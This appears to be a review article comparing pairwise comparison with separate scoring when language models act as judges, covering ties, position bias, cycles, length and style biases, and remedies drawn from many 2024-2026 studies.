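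| Judge | Scoring | Ranking a group | Comparing two | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Comparing two descriptions beat scoring by 8.2 points for Flash-Lite (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 11.2) and by 9.9 points for Flash (6.2 to 13.6). Both intervals exclude zero, so chance is unlikely to explain either gain.

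Yu had predicted that the gap would be narrower for the stronger judge, but it was wider. Flash ranked descriptions slightly better than Flash-Lite and scored them slightly worse. Half of Flash's scores were either 0 (274 descriptions) or 9 (731 descriptions). A better judge can therefore produce worse scores if it uses less of the scale.

The table also shows roughly how much ties lower the accuracy of scoring. Without the tied pairs, Flash-Lite's scores order about 63% of pairs correctly and Flash's about 61%. If each judge had ordered its tied pairs as accurately as the rest, Flash-Lite would have closed nearly all of its gap to ranking, but Flash only about half. These estimates favor scoring, since tied pairs are probably harder to order than average.

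All the accuracies are low, partly because the prompt didn't mention that the simulator withholds the landing bonus if the engines are still firing slightly when time runs out, even if the lander is standing still. Both judges almost always preferred the right outcome when exactly one lander had crashed. When the outcomes were nearly equal, accuracy was close to chance in every format.

### Grading essays

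Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, had language models grade essays by comparison. The model compares each pair of essays in both orders, and contradictory answers count as a tie. A small RankNet is then trained on 5,000 sampled pairs to score each essay from a numerical representation of its text. A linear formula rescales these scores so that the lowest-scoring essay gets the lowest possible grade and the highest-scoring essay gets the highest.

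They compared this method with two kinds of scoring. In one, the model gives each essay a single grade. In the other, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024, a model writes a rubric for each trait of a good essay, scores the traits one by one and combines the scores. They measured agreement with human grades using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalises errors by the square of their size. The TOEFL11 essays are by learners of English, and the ASAP essays are by school pupils. Each cell lists the results for single grades, trait rubrics and comparisons, in that order.

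| Model | TOEFL11 | ASAP |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.133, 0.594, 0.536 | 0.429, 0.511, 0.617 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.170, 0.373, 0.608 | 0.315, 0.346, 0.635 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.021, 0.356, 0.633 | 0.194, 0.391, 0.670 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.122, 0.533, 0.658 | 0.426, 0.485, 0.630 |

The most striking result is for Llama-3.1-8B on TOEFL11, where comparing essays instead of scoring them raised agreement from a kappa of 0.021 to 0.633. A kappa of 0.021 is barely better than random grading, so almost any method would have seemed a large improvement. Trait rubrics alone raised the same model's kappa to 0.356. With Mistral-7B, trait rubrics did better than comparing on TOEFL11, probably because that model gave inconsistent judgments on 51.4% of pairs when the order of the essays was swapped.

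Kappa also exaggerates the advantage of comparing if the question is only how well each method orders essays. Suppose three essays deserve grades of 2, 3 and 4, and a strict judge gives them 1, 2 and 3. The judge's order is perfect, but kappa is only 0.57. The comparison scores were stretched over the whole grade range, which can prevent this kind of error, but the single grades were not adjusted this way.

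### Predicting which exam questions are hard

Correlations between two orderings avoid this problem. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) used them to test how well models predict which questions real candidates find hard. The questions came from two American licensing exams, the USMLE for doctors and the PANCE for physician assistants. Six open models either rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 or compared it with about 40 others, with each pair shown in both orders. The Bradley–Terry model turned the comparisons into scores.

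Comparing gave a higher correlation than scoring in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and exam. For the best model, Gemma 4 31B, it raised the correlation from 0.349 to 0.424 on the USMLE and from 0.411 to 0.439 on the PANCE. The exception was the weakest judge, Gemma 3 27B, on the PANCE, where the correlation fell from 0.154 to 0.062.

The two methods were not tested on equal terms, because the model read each question about 80 times when comparing and only once when rating. The prompts also differed. The model was told to act as a candidate when comparing and as an experienced question writer when rating. Xiong and colleagues repeated the analysis with fewer comparisons, which makes the test fairer. The table gives the average correlation over the six models.

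| Judgements per question | USMLE | PANCE |
|---|---|---|
| One rating | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 5 comparisons | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 40 comparisons | 0.31 | 0.26 |

With five comparisons per question, the advantage is about half as large on the USMLE and almost gone on the PANCE. Even five comparisons, each run in both orders, require ten judgments of each question. Part of the benefit credited to comparing therefore comes from asking the model more often. The study did not include the natural control, an average of ten ratings per question.

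An older study on reading questions found a wider gap. According to Xiong and colleagues, Raina and Gales (2024) got a correlation of 0.404 when ChatGPT-3.5 made comparisons and 0.183 when it gave ratings.

### Do both formats favour the same judges?

A developer choosing a judge may want to know whether a model that compares well also scores well. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generated pairs of chatbot conversations about the same source document and planted a single flaw in one conversation of each pair. The flaw might be a made-up answer, an unnecessary refusal or a contradiction of something the chatbot said earlier. On 100 of these pairs, 21 models both compared the two conversations and scored each separately from 1 to 10.

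The two formats ranked the 21 judges similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.809. Kendall's tau was 0.660, so the formats agreed on which judge was better in about 83% of pairs. Chance probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because when Tang and colleagues kept only a tenth of the judgements in their main pairwise test, the ranking of judges still had a correlation above 0.95 with the full one.

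In Tang and colleagues' setup, scoring tests whether a judge puts two conversations in the right order without seeing them together. They picked each pair's winner by the higher score, so a judge whose scores are all three points too high would pick the same winners. They therefore overstate the contrast when they explain the difference by saying that comparing tests whether a judge can tell two conversations apart, while scoring tests whether its scores are calibrated.

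The scores do contain information that a bare preference lacks. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversations more than 4 points above the flawed ones, while the gap was less than 1 point for the three weakest judges.

### Why comparing helps

Comparing could be more accurate because it avoids tied scores, because it removes changes in the judge's standard between prompts, or because the judge detects more when it is given both texts.

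The evidence is strongest for ties, which account for most of the improvement in Landesberg's matched pairs and at least some of it in Yu's test. GPT-5 might give two answers an 85 because it tends to use round numbers, even when it can detect that one is slightly better, or it might not detect the difference until it is given the answers together. Direct comparison can't separate these explanations, because it both shows the judge the two answers together and pushes it to choose.

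One way to separate them is to break the ties without showing the judge both answers. For 500 requests, Landesberg had the judge score each answer five times and averaged the scores. Averaging cut the share of requests with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised the share of correct choices only from 48.4% to 51.4%. The improvement would probably have been larger if single scores had merely hidden differences the judge had already noticed. The judge didn't also compare the same answers directly, so we can't tell how much of the gap averaging closed.

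A judge that reads each text in a separate prompt may be stricter in one than in the next, and comparing cancels such differences, as it does for human assessors. Averaging five scores also removes most of the random variation between calls, so the same result suggests that this variation is a minor cause of error. Averaging does not remove differences in strictness that depend on the text. If a model marks long answers more leniently, for example, it will do so all five times.

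There is little direct evidence that a model's standard changes from text to text. The repair experiment by Liu and colleagues shows only that models' standards differ from people's. Xiong and colleagues suggest that ratings of difficulty suffer because the model has little information about the candidates. That alone would make all the ratings too high or too low without changing their order. The order would suffer only if the model made different assumptions about the candidates for different questions.

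In Landesberg's data, comparing also improved accuracy on pairs without tied scores, from 75% to about 84%, which is the best sign that models benefit from seeing both texts. An experiment could test this by asking a judge to score two texts shown together. The reranking study by Godfrey and colleagues came close to this test, but the scores its models gave while ranking a list were worse than independent scores more often than they were better. Seeing other texts therefore doesn't reliably produce better scores, although it may still help a judge choose between two.

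### Can better scoring close the gap?

A finer scale can reduce ties, but it helps only if the judge uses the extra levels. In document reranking, moving from two grades to seven closed about four-fifths of GPT-4o's gap to listwise ranking. GPT-5, however, used only about 20 of the 101 available scores, and when Landesberg rounded its scores to 20 levels, the results hardly changed.

Averaging over token probabilities gets a finer score from the same answer. Before it writes a score, a model assigns a probability to each possible number. Suppose it gives one essay a 10% chance of a 6, a 60% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8, and another essay chances of 10%, 50% and 40%. Its most likely answer is 7 for both, but the weighted averages break the tie at 7.2 and 7.3. Landesberg's average of five scores is a rough version of this method, and its small gain suggests that the method may not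 help much. The yes/no scores in Qin and colleagues' reranking experiments also used token probabilities, which made exact ties unlikely, but they still ranked documents much less well than comparisons did.

Asking for reasoning before the score didn't help GPT-5 either. On 300 requests, the share of correct choices fell from 39% to 35% with step-by-step reasoning, a drop small enough to be chance, while answers grew from 6 tokens to 287.

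Recalibrating scores can't solve the problem because it doesn't correct their order. Landesberg applied isotonic regression to the scores of five judges. The overall correlation with the reference labels rose by about 23%, but recovery fell by 0.3 points. Adding answer length to the calibration raised recovery by 2.6 points because it broke ties. However, the share of untied pairs in the right order fell by 3.7 points, so length was a poor guide to quality.

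An independent measure of quality is a better tie-breaker. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) combined a language model's coarse fluency scores with measurements of pauses and speaking speed for 130 recordings of people learning English. The timing measurements alone had a rank correlation of 0.764 with the average human rating, and the combination reached 0.818. This approach needs something relevant to measure, which is harder to find for the quality of an argument than for fluency.

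Detailed rubrics have helped more, but unevenly. On TOEFL11, trait rubrics closed 46% to 77% of the gap between single grades and comparisons for three of the models that Shibata and Miyamura tested, and for Mistral-7B, grading with rubrics beat comparing. On ASAP, the rubrics closed 10% to 44% of the gap for four models but slightly lowered GPT-4o's kappa, from 0.509 to 0.491, compared with 0.653 for its comparisons.

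A language model judge can mark inaccurately even when it has a reference answer. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four models a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme for each of 14 high-school mathematics problems. The models then marked 224 student solutions, reasoning about each before giving a mark. The most accurate model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, gave the same mark as the expert on 37.9% of solutions and was off by at least two points on 26.3%. A second person who marked 50 of the solutions agreed with the expert on 82% of them and never differed by two points or more.

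The same models were more accurate on solutions written by language models, where Qwen 3.5 Plus matched the expert 57.8% of the time. In the cases Mao and colleagues examined closely, the judge often gave partial credit that the marking scheme didn't allow, or overlooked gaps in the logic. The study measured errors in the marks, not their order, so it doesn't show whether comparing solutions would have worked better.

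Using a stronger judge can matter more than any of these changes to the scoring. On a shared sample of 500 Chatbot Arena requests, recovery from single scores ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2. For the medical exams, a single rating per question from Claude Opus 5 correlated with real difficulty at 0.443 and 0.488 on the test questions. A model combining basic question features with Gemma 4's comparisons, which took about 80 readings of each question, reached 0.425 and 0.450.

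## When do comparisons by language models mislead?

Comparisons mislead most when two texts are nearly equal in quality. A language model usually still picks one, and its choice may depend on chance, on the order of the texts or on a superficial difference such as length. Repeating comparisons, swapping the order and combining many results reduces the effects of chance and order, but requires more model calls. A consistent preference for a superficial feature is harder to remove, and scoring each text separately sometimes only hides it.

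### Forced choices between near-equals

Yagubyan (2026) concludes in *The Coin Flip Judge?* that comparing two answers can produce a winner even when the difference between them is weak or nonexistent. The study gave two OpenAI models 29 questions with two good answers each. Each model compared the answers 50 times, in random order, and scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's went against the model's own majority verdict for that question. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini.

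The significance test compared the two sets of answers across all 29 questions and found no significant difference in scores, but the two answers to a particular question could still differ. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the averages of 50 scores for two equally good answers would differ by about 0.1 points by chance. The observed gaps are two to four times as large. Similar scores are also weak evidence of equal quality. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 could usually pick the better of two answers it had scored equally.

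A flipped verdict isn't necessarily an error. In the Bradley–Terry model, a judge should be close to evenly split between two nearly equal texts. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) uses this to argue that researchers worry too much about inconsistent judges. If two texts' scores differ by Δ, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts, log σ(Δ) and log σ(−Δ), also differ by Δ. A flip is therefore weak evidence against the judge when the scores differ by 0.1, but strong evidence when they differ by 3.

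One study tested six small models on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability, and on 200 pupils' essays. Each model saw every pair in both orders. The table shows how often three of the models chose the same school text both times, and how well their rankings matched the teachers'.

| Judge | Consistent on the closest quarter of pairs | Consistent on the furthest quarter | Rank correlation with teachers |
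|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |

Gemma-3-4B gave contradictory answers on 78% of all pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 22%, yet they ranked the texts about equally well. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the pairs furthest apart and 0.25 with consistency on the closest pairs. The sample is small, with only six models, but the difference is large.

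This defence of inconsistent judges relies on averaging over many comparisons, so it does not apply when a developer uses a single comparison to choose between two answers. Brocai and Becker also accept that close pairs matter more when a leaderboard ranks systems of similar quality.

Repeating a comparison helps if the judge picks one answer clearly more often than the other. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% agreement took 11 trials. For the 15 least stable questions, even 50 trials weren't enough to reach 95%. If a judge picks one answer 55% of the time, a majority of 11 verdicts favours that answer only about 63% of the time. Turning off random sampling takes less compute. It cut the share of minority verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but a stable verdict on a near-equal pair may still be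 arbitrary.

Language models don't always declare a tie between equally good answers, even when they are allowed to. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), four open models judged pairs of answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well. The prompt allowed ties, but the models declared one in only 2% to 7% of pairs. When they scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs.

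Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had more success by giving the model an "Equal" option and asking it to reflect on each criterion before deciding. This cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% in all eight settings they tried. The reflection makes each answer longer, and some pairs end up without a winner. Their measure also favours ties, because a judge that always answered "Equal" would never disagree with itself.

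### What a swap turns into a tie

The usual remedy for position bias, as in Pairwise Ranking Prompting, is to compare the texts in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Suppose a model slightly prefers passage B to passage C, with log-odds of 0.5, and that coming first adds 1 to either passage's log-odds. The log-odds for B are then 1.5 when B comes first and -0.5 when C does, so the verdicts conflict and the method records a tie despite the model's slight preference for B.

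| Order in the prompt | Log-odds for the first passage | Chance of choosing it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then C | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 82% | B |
| C, then B | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | 62% | C |

The first passage wins both times, so the program records a tie. This cancels the bias, but it also discards the model's preference for B, which shows in the gap between 82% and 62%. *LLM-RankFusion* (Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues, 2026) keeps this information by subtracting the second log-odds from the first and halving the result. Here that gives (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5, the model's true preference. The method is exact if position adds the same amount to the first passage's log-odds in both orders.

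On the 2019 TREC queries, this correction raised nDCG by 1.3 to 4.2 points out of 100 for the seven models tested. Adding a worked example to the prompt, in which the same passage wins in both orders, brought the total gain to 1.5 to 6.1 points, although the example alone made two models worse. The correction needs no more calls than recording ties does, but it works only if the model's interface provides output probabilities.

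When a model's probabilities are unavailable, calling a pair a tie if swapping the answers changes the verdict discards very little information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with reference verdicts. When a judge chose the same answer in both orders, its first verdict was right 60% to 69% of the time. When its choice changed with the order, its first verdict was right only 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance.

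Asking twice doubles the number of calls. *Will the Judge Flip?* suggests avoiding some of them by using the model's internal activations just before the first verdict to predict whether a swap would change it. The predictions were better than those based on other information from the first call, but they require access to the model's internals. Asking once in a random order requires no extra calls. This spreads the bias evenly over many pairs, but each verdict remains biased.

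### How common is position bias?

Zarei and colleagues had four models compare summaries, all of the same relative length, of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. When the models had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed the choice in 24% of pairs for the most stable combination of model and prompt layout, and in 53% for the least stable. Choosing at random would give 50%. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgements of chatbot answers that contain advertising, the average error after a swap was 31.4% across eight judges, and the lowest was 24.4%.

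The position that judges favoured depended on the layout of the prompt. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout that Zarei and colleagues tested, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary was first in both orders 52 times as often as it chose whichever was second in both. When the article came after the summaries, the model chose the second 3.6 times as often as the first. Results for one prompt may therefore not apply to another.

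Newer and larger models tend to have less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first position's share of wins is from 50%, and reports 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. But this measure can be zero even for an unreliable judge, because opposite biases cancel out. For example, if a judge compared each pair in both orders and always chose whichever text came first for 15% of pairs and whichever came second for another 15%, it would contradict itself on 30% of pairs but still measure zero.

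The bias also varies by task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an overall bias of only 4.1 points in *Reliability without Validity*. But *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons of summaries in which swapping the order changed the same model's verdict. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these, and whichever came first in only one.

Scoring texts one at a time avoids this bias, but the scores can depend on the order of other parts of the prompt. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering the criteria in a scoring rubric changed which candidate scored highest for 15% to 41% of prompts.

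### How cycles arise

A judge can be consistent on every pair and still prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. This can happen if the judge gives the most weight to whatever differs most between the two texts. Suppose three summaries have the following qualities.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 4 |

X beats Y on accuracy, Y beats Z on clarity, and Z beats X on detail, because each comparison is decided by the quality on which the two summaries differ most. A judge that added up the scores for the three qualities using fixed weights could never produce a cycle. With equal weights, for example, all three summaries would score 7.

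*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) examines such contradictions in comparisons of chatbot answers. For groups of three chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of the instructions, and the rate was highest when all three were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that random verdicts would produce.

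Much of this comes from position bias. The order of the answers affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo sometimes produced cycles even when the order made no difference. Xu and colleagues attribute these cycles to criteria that shift from pair to pair, as in the example, though they did not test this directly.

More recent studies have found few true cycles once conflicting verdicts are counted as ties. Brocai and Becker found essentially none for any of their six models. Zarei and colleagues found cycles in at most 1.7% of the groups of three summaries where the judge had a consistent winner in every pair. In some settings, though, fewer than a fifth of the groups met that condition.

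Zeng and colleagues had seven models compare all pairs among 100 passages for each query. Of the 161,700 groups of three passages, between 2.6% and 6.0% were inconsistent. At least 98% of the inconsistent groups involved ties. In most of them, a model tied B with C and C with D but preferred one of B and D to the other. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because two differences too small to detect can add up to one large enough to detect.

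Written reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Xu and colleagues found that asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason step by step reduced its position bias but made its preferences less transitive. Letting it declare a tie made both problems worse, although Zarei and colleagues found that combining ties with reflection helped. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also reports that reasoning made pairwise judges more accurate but less transitive.

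### Repairs with more comparisons or more judges

Ties and cycles do the most harm to methods that use few comparisons, such as sliding passes through a list. Some leaderboards compare every chatbot with a single fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots this way, using each one as the opponent in turn, and only a fifth kept the same rank throughout.

They instead compare every chatbot with every other and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This raised the rank correlation with human preferences from 0.950 to 0.964 when they corrected for answer length, and from 0.814 to 0.854 when they didn't. It takes 190 pairings instead of 19, each covering the full set of instructions. They also propose a tournament that needs fewer pairings because it matches a new chatbot with opponents close to its current estimated strength. With 20 chatbots on the leaderboard, it places the new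 one in only five pairings, and its rankings are almost as good.

Zeng and colleagues combine several complete rankings of the same passages. One of their methods, the Borda count, gives each passage points for its position in each ranking and sorts by the totals. Combining rankings from six models raised nDCG by 0.1 to 0.8 points over the best single model, but took about six times as much computation. When the rankings have equal weight, a poor one can also make the combined ranking worse than the best single one. In one test where models compared several passages per prompt, two models had nDCGs of 71.1 and 63.3, and their combined ranking had 64.2.

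A jury of language models can give better judges more weight. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, extend the Bradley–Terry model with a noise level t for each judge:

P(judge *k* prefers *i* to *j*) = σ((sᵢ − sⱼ) / tₖ).

If two texts' scores differ by 1, a judge with noise level t = 0.5 prefers the higher-scoring one with 88% probability, and a judge with t = 4 with only 56%. The fitting procedure estimates the scores and noise levels together from the judges' preference probabilities, without human labels. Less noisy judges have more influence on the scores.

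They tested this with eight small open models on SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings. The jury's rankings had an average correlation of 0.505 with the human ones, compared with 0.494 for a Bradley–Terry fit that weighted all judges equally. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504. The jury therefore did little more than match its best member while using several times as much computation, but it didn't require knowing which member was best.

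The estimated noise levels mostly reflect how consistent a judge's verdicts are with one another, and they had a correlation of about 0.9 with a measure of cycles. That measure probably includes position effects too, since it averaged 0.44 in one test with six texts, where at most 0.40 of the groups of three can be true cycles. More seriously, a judge can be consistent without being accurate. Qian and colleagues warn that if most judges consistently prefer longer answers, the jury will prefer them too. The method also needs output probabilities, so they used only open models.

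### Does comparing amplify bias?

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Comparative Trap* that comparing makes language models more susceptible to superficial differences. They give the example of an interviewer choosing between two candidates for a research job, who picks the more fluent speaker and overlooks the other's better technical skills. They tested language models as judges on ordinary pairs of chatbot answers and on misleading pairs, in which the worse answer looked better but didn't follow the instructions. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of scoring, then of comparing.

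| Judge | Misleading pairs | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52%, 36% | 52%, 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78%, 68% | 62%, 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83%, 78% | 55%, 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88%, 86% | 52%, 69% |

Scoring was more accurate than comparing on the misleading pairs but less accurate on the ordinary ones. On misleading pairs, comparing trailed by 16 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo and by 2 with GPT-4o. However, the researchers used different scoring methods for the two datasets. For misleading pairs, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each, which breaks most ties. For ordinary pairs, they used the plain score, so ties probably explain part of scoring's poor results there.

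The researchers also asked judges to list each answer's strengths and weaknesses before choosing. In 64 of the 100 wrong decisions they examined, the judge correctly described the worse answer's flaws but still chose it. Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the model assess each answer separately, then compare the two with both assessments in the prompt. On misleading pairs, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68% to 78% but barely changed GPT-4o's. On ordinary pairs, it lowered accuracy by about 3 points for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. PREPAIR takes one extra call for each text, but a program can reuse the assessments across comparisons, so ranking 100 documents would take only 100 extra calls.

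Tripathi and colleagues found a similar effect with four open models. They had another model rewrite the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing the facts. The rewritten answer then won about 35% of direct comparisons, but its score overtook the other answer's in only 9% of cases. Some of these reversals may be legitimate, since the rewriting can also make an answer clearer.

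### Does scoring only hide it?

A bias can change more verdicts when a model compares answers than when it scores them, even if the bias is equally strong in both cases. Suppose a model overrates assertive answers by a tenth of a point. If it rounds its scores to whole numbers, the bias changes only about one score in ten. But the same bias could decide every direct comparison between an assertive answer and an otherwise equal one. Scoring would then look more robust only because rounding hides the bias in most scores.

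Research on speech supports this reading. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had language models that accept audio judge pairs of recordings that were identical except that one was 6 decibels louder. All five models that could compare recordings favoured the louder one, with an average win rate of 57.8%, counting ties as half a win. Their scores hardly changed with loudness, and one model gave both versions identical scores despite favouring the louder one in comparisons. Human listeners chose the louder recording even more often, 61.2% of the time. Loudness may thus affect both people and models, although it isn't evidence of better speech.

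The models differed more from people when one recording said the same thing in more words. When comparing recordings, they preferred the wordier one 70.7% of the time, compared with 54.7% for human listeners, but their scores for individual recordings showed no consistent preference. Huo and colleagues conclude that comparing two recordings directly exposes small biases and gives them more influence on the result.

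Pairs in which the more appealing answer is clearly worse can help separate the two explanations, because a small bias shouldn't reverse a large difference in quality in either format. Tripathi and colleagues tested two large open models on pairs in which one answer followed three formatting instructions and the other broke some of them. When the worse answer broke one or two instructions, making it more assertive sharply lowered the accuracy of comparisons but hardly affected scoring. Coarse scores can't explain this result, because the scores still reflected the broken instructions. Together with the results on misleading pairs, this suggests that some models give superficial features more weight when comparing than when scoring. It is unclear whether the strongest models of 2026 still do so, since the gap was already small for GPT-4o.

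Other biases exist in both formats. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven models choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language. Most of the models favoured English answers. This may be partly because models favour text that is more predictable to them, but the preference for English remained when the answers were equally predictable. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models also gave lower scores to texts in languages with less training data. They did not test scoring in their own experiments, so their results don't show whether comparing makes the bias stronger.

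Comparing only answers in the same language removes the direct advantage of English, but it doesn't make the models equally accurate in every language. They did best in European languages and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where the accuracy of two models was close to chance.

Swapping the order of two items doesn't remove a judge's preference for English, loudness or length, because the favoured item wins in both positions. Removing the difference before judging works better. Zarei and colleagues found that the longer of two summaries won 74% of decided comparisons. After the models rewrote each summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the figure fell to 57%. Most summaries took only modest extra work, though four of the 800 still missed the target after 100 attempts. Adjusting the volume of recordings takes even less work. A search engine usually can't rewrite the documents it ranks,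 so it needs a judge that ignores their length and style.
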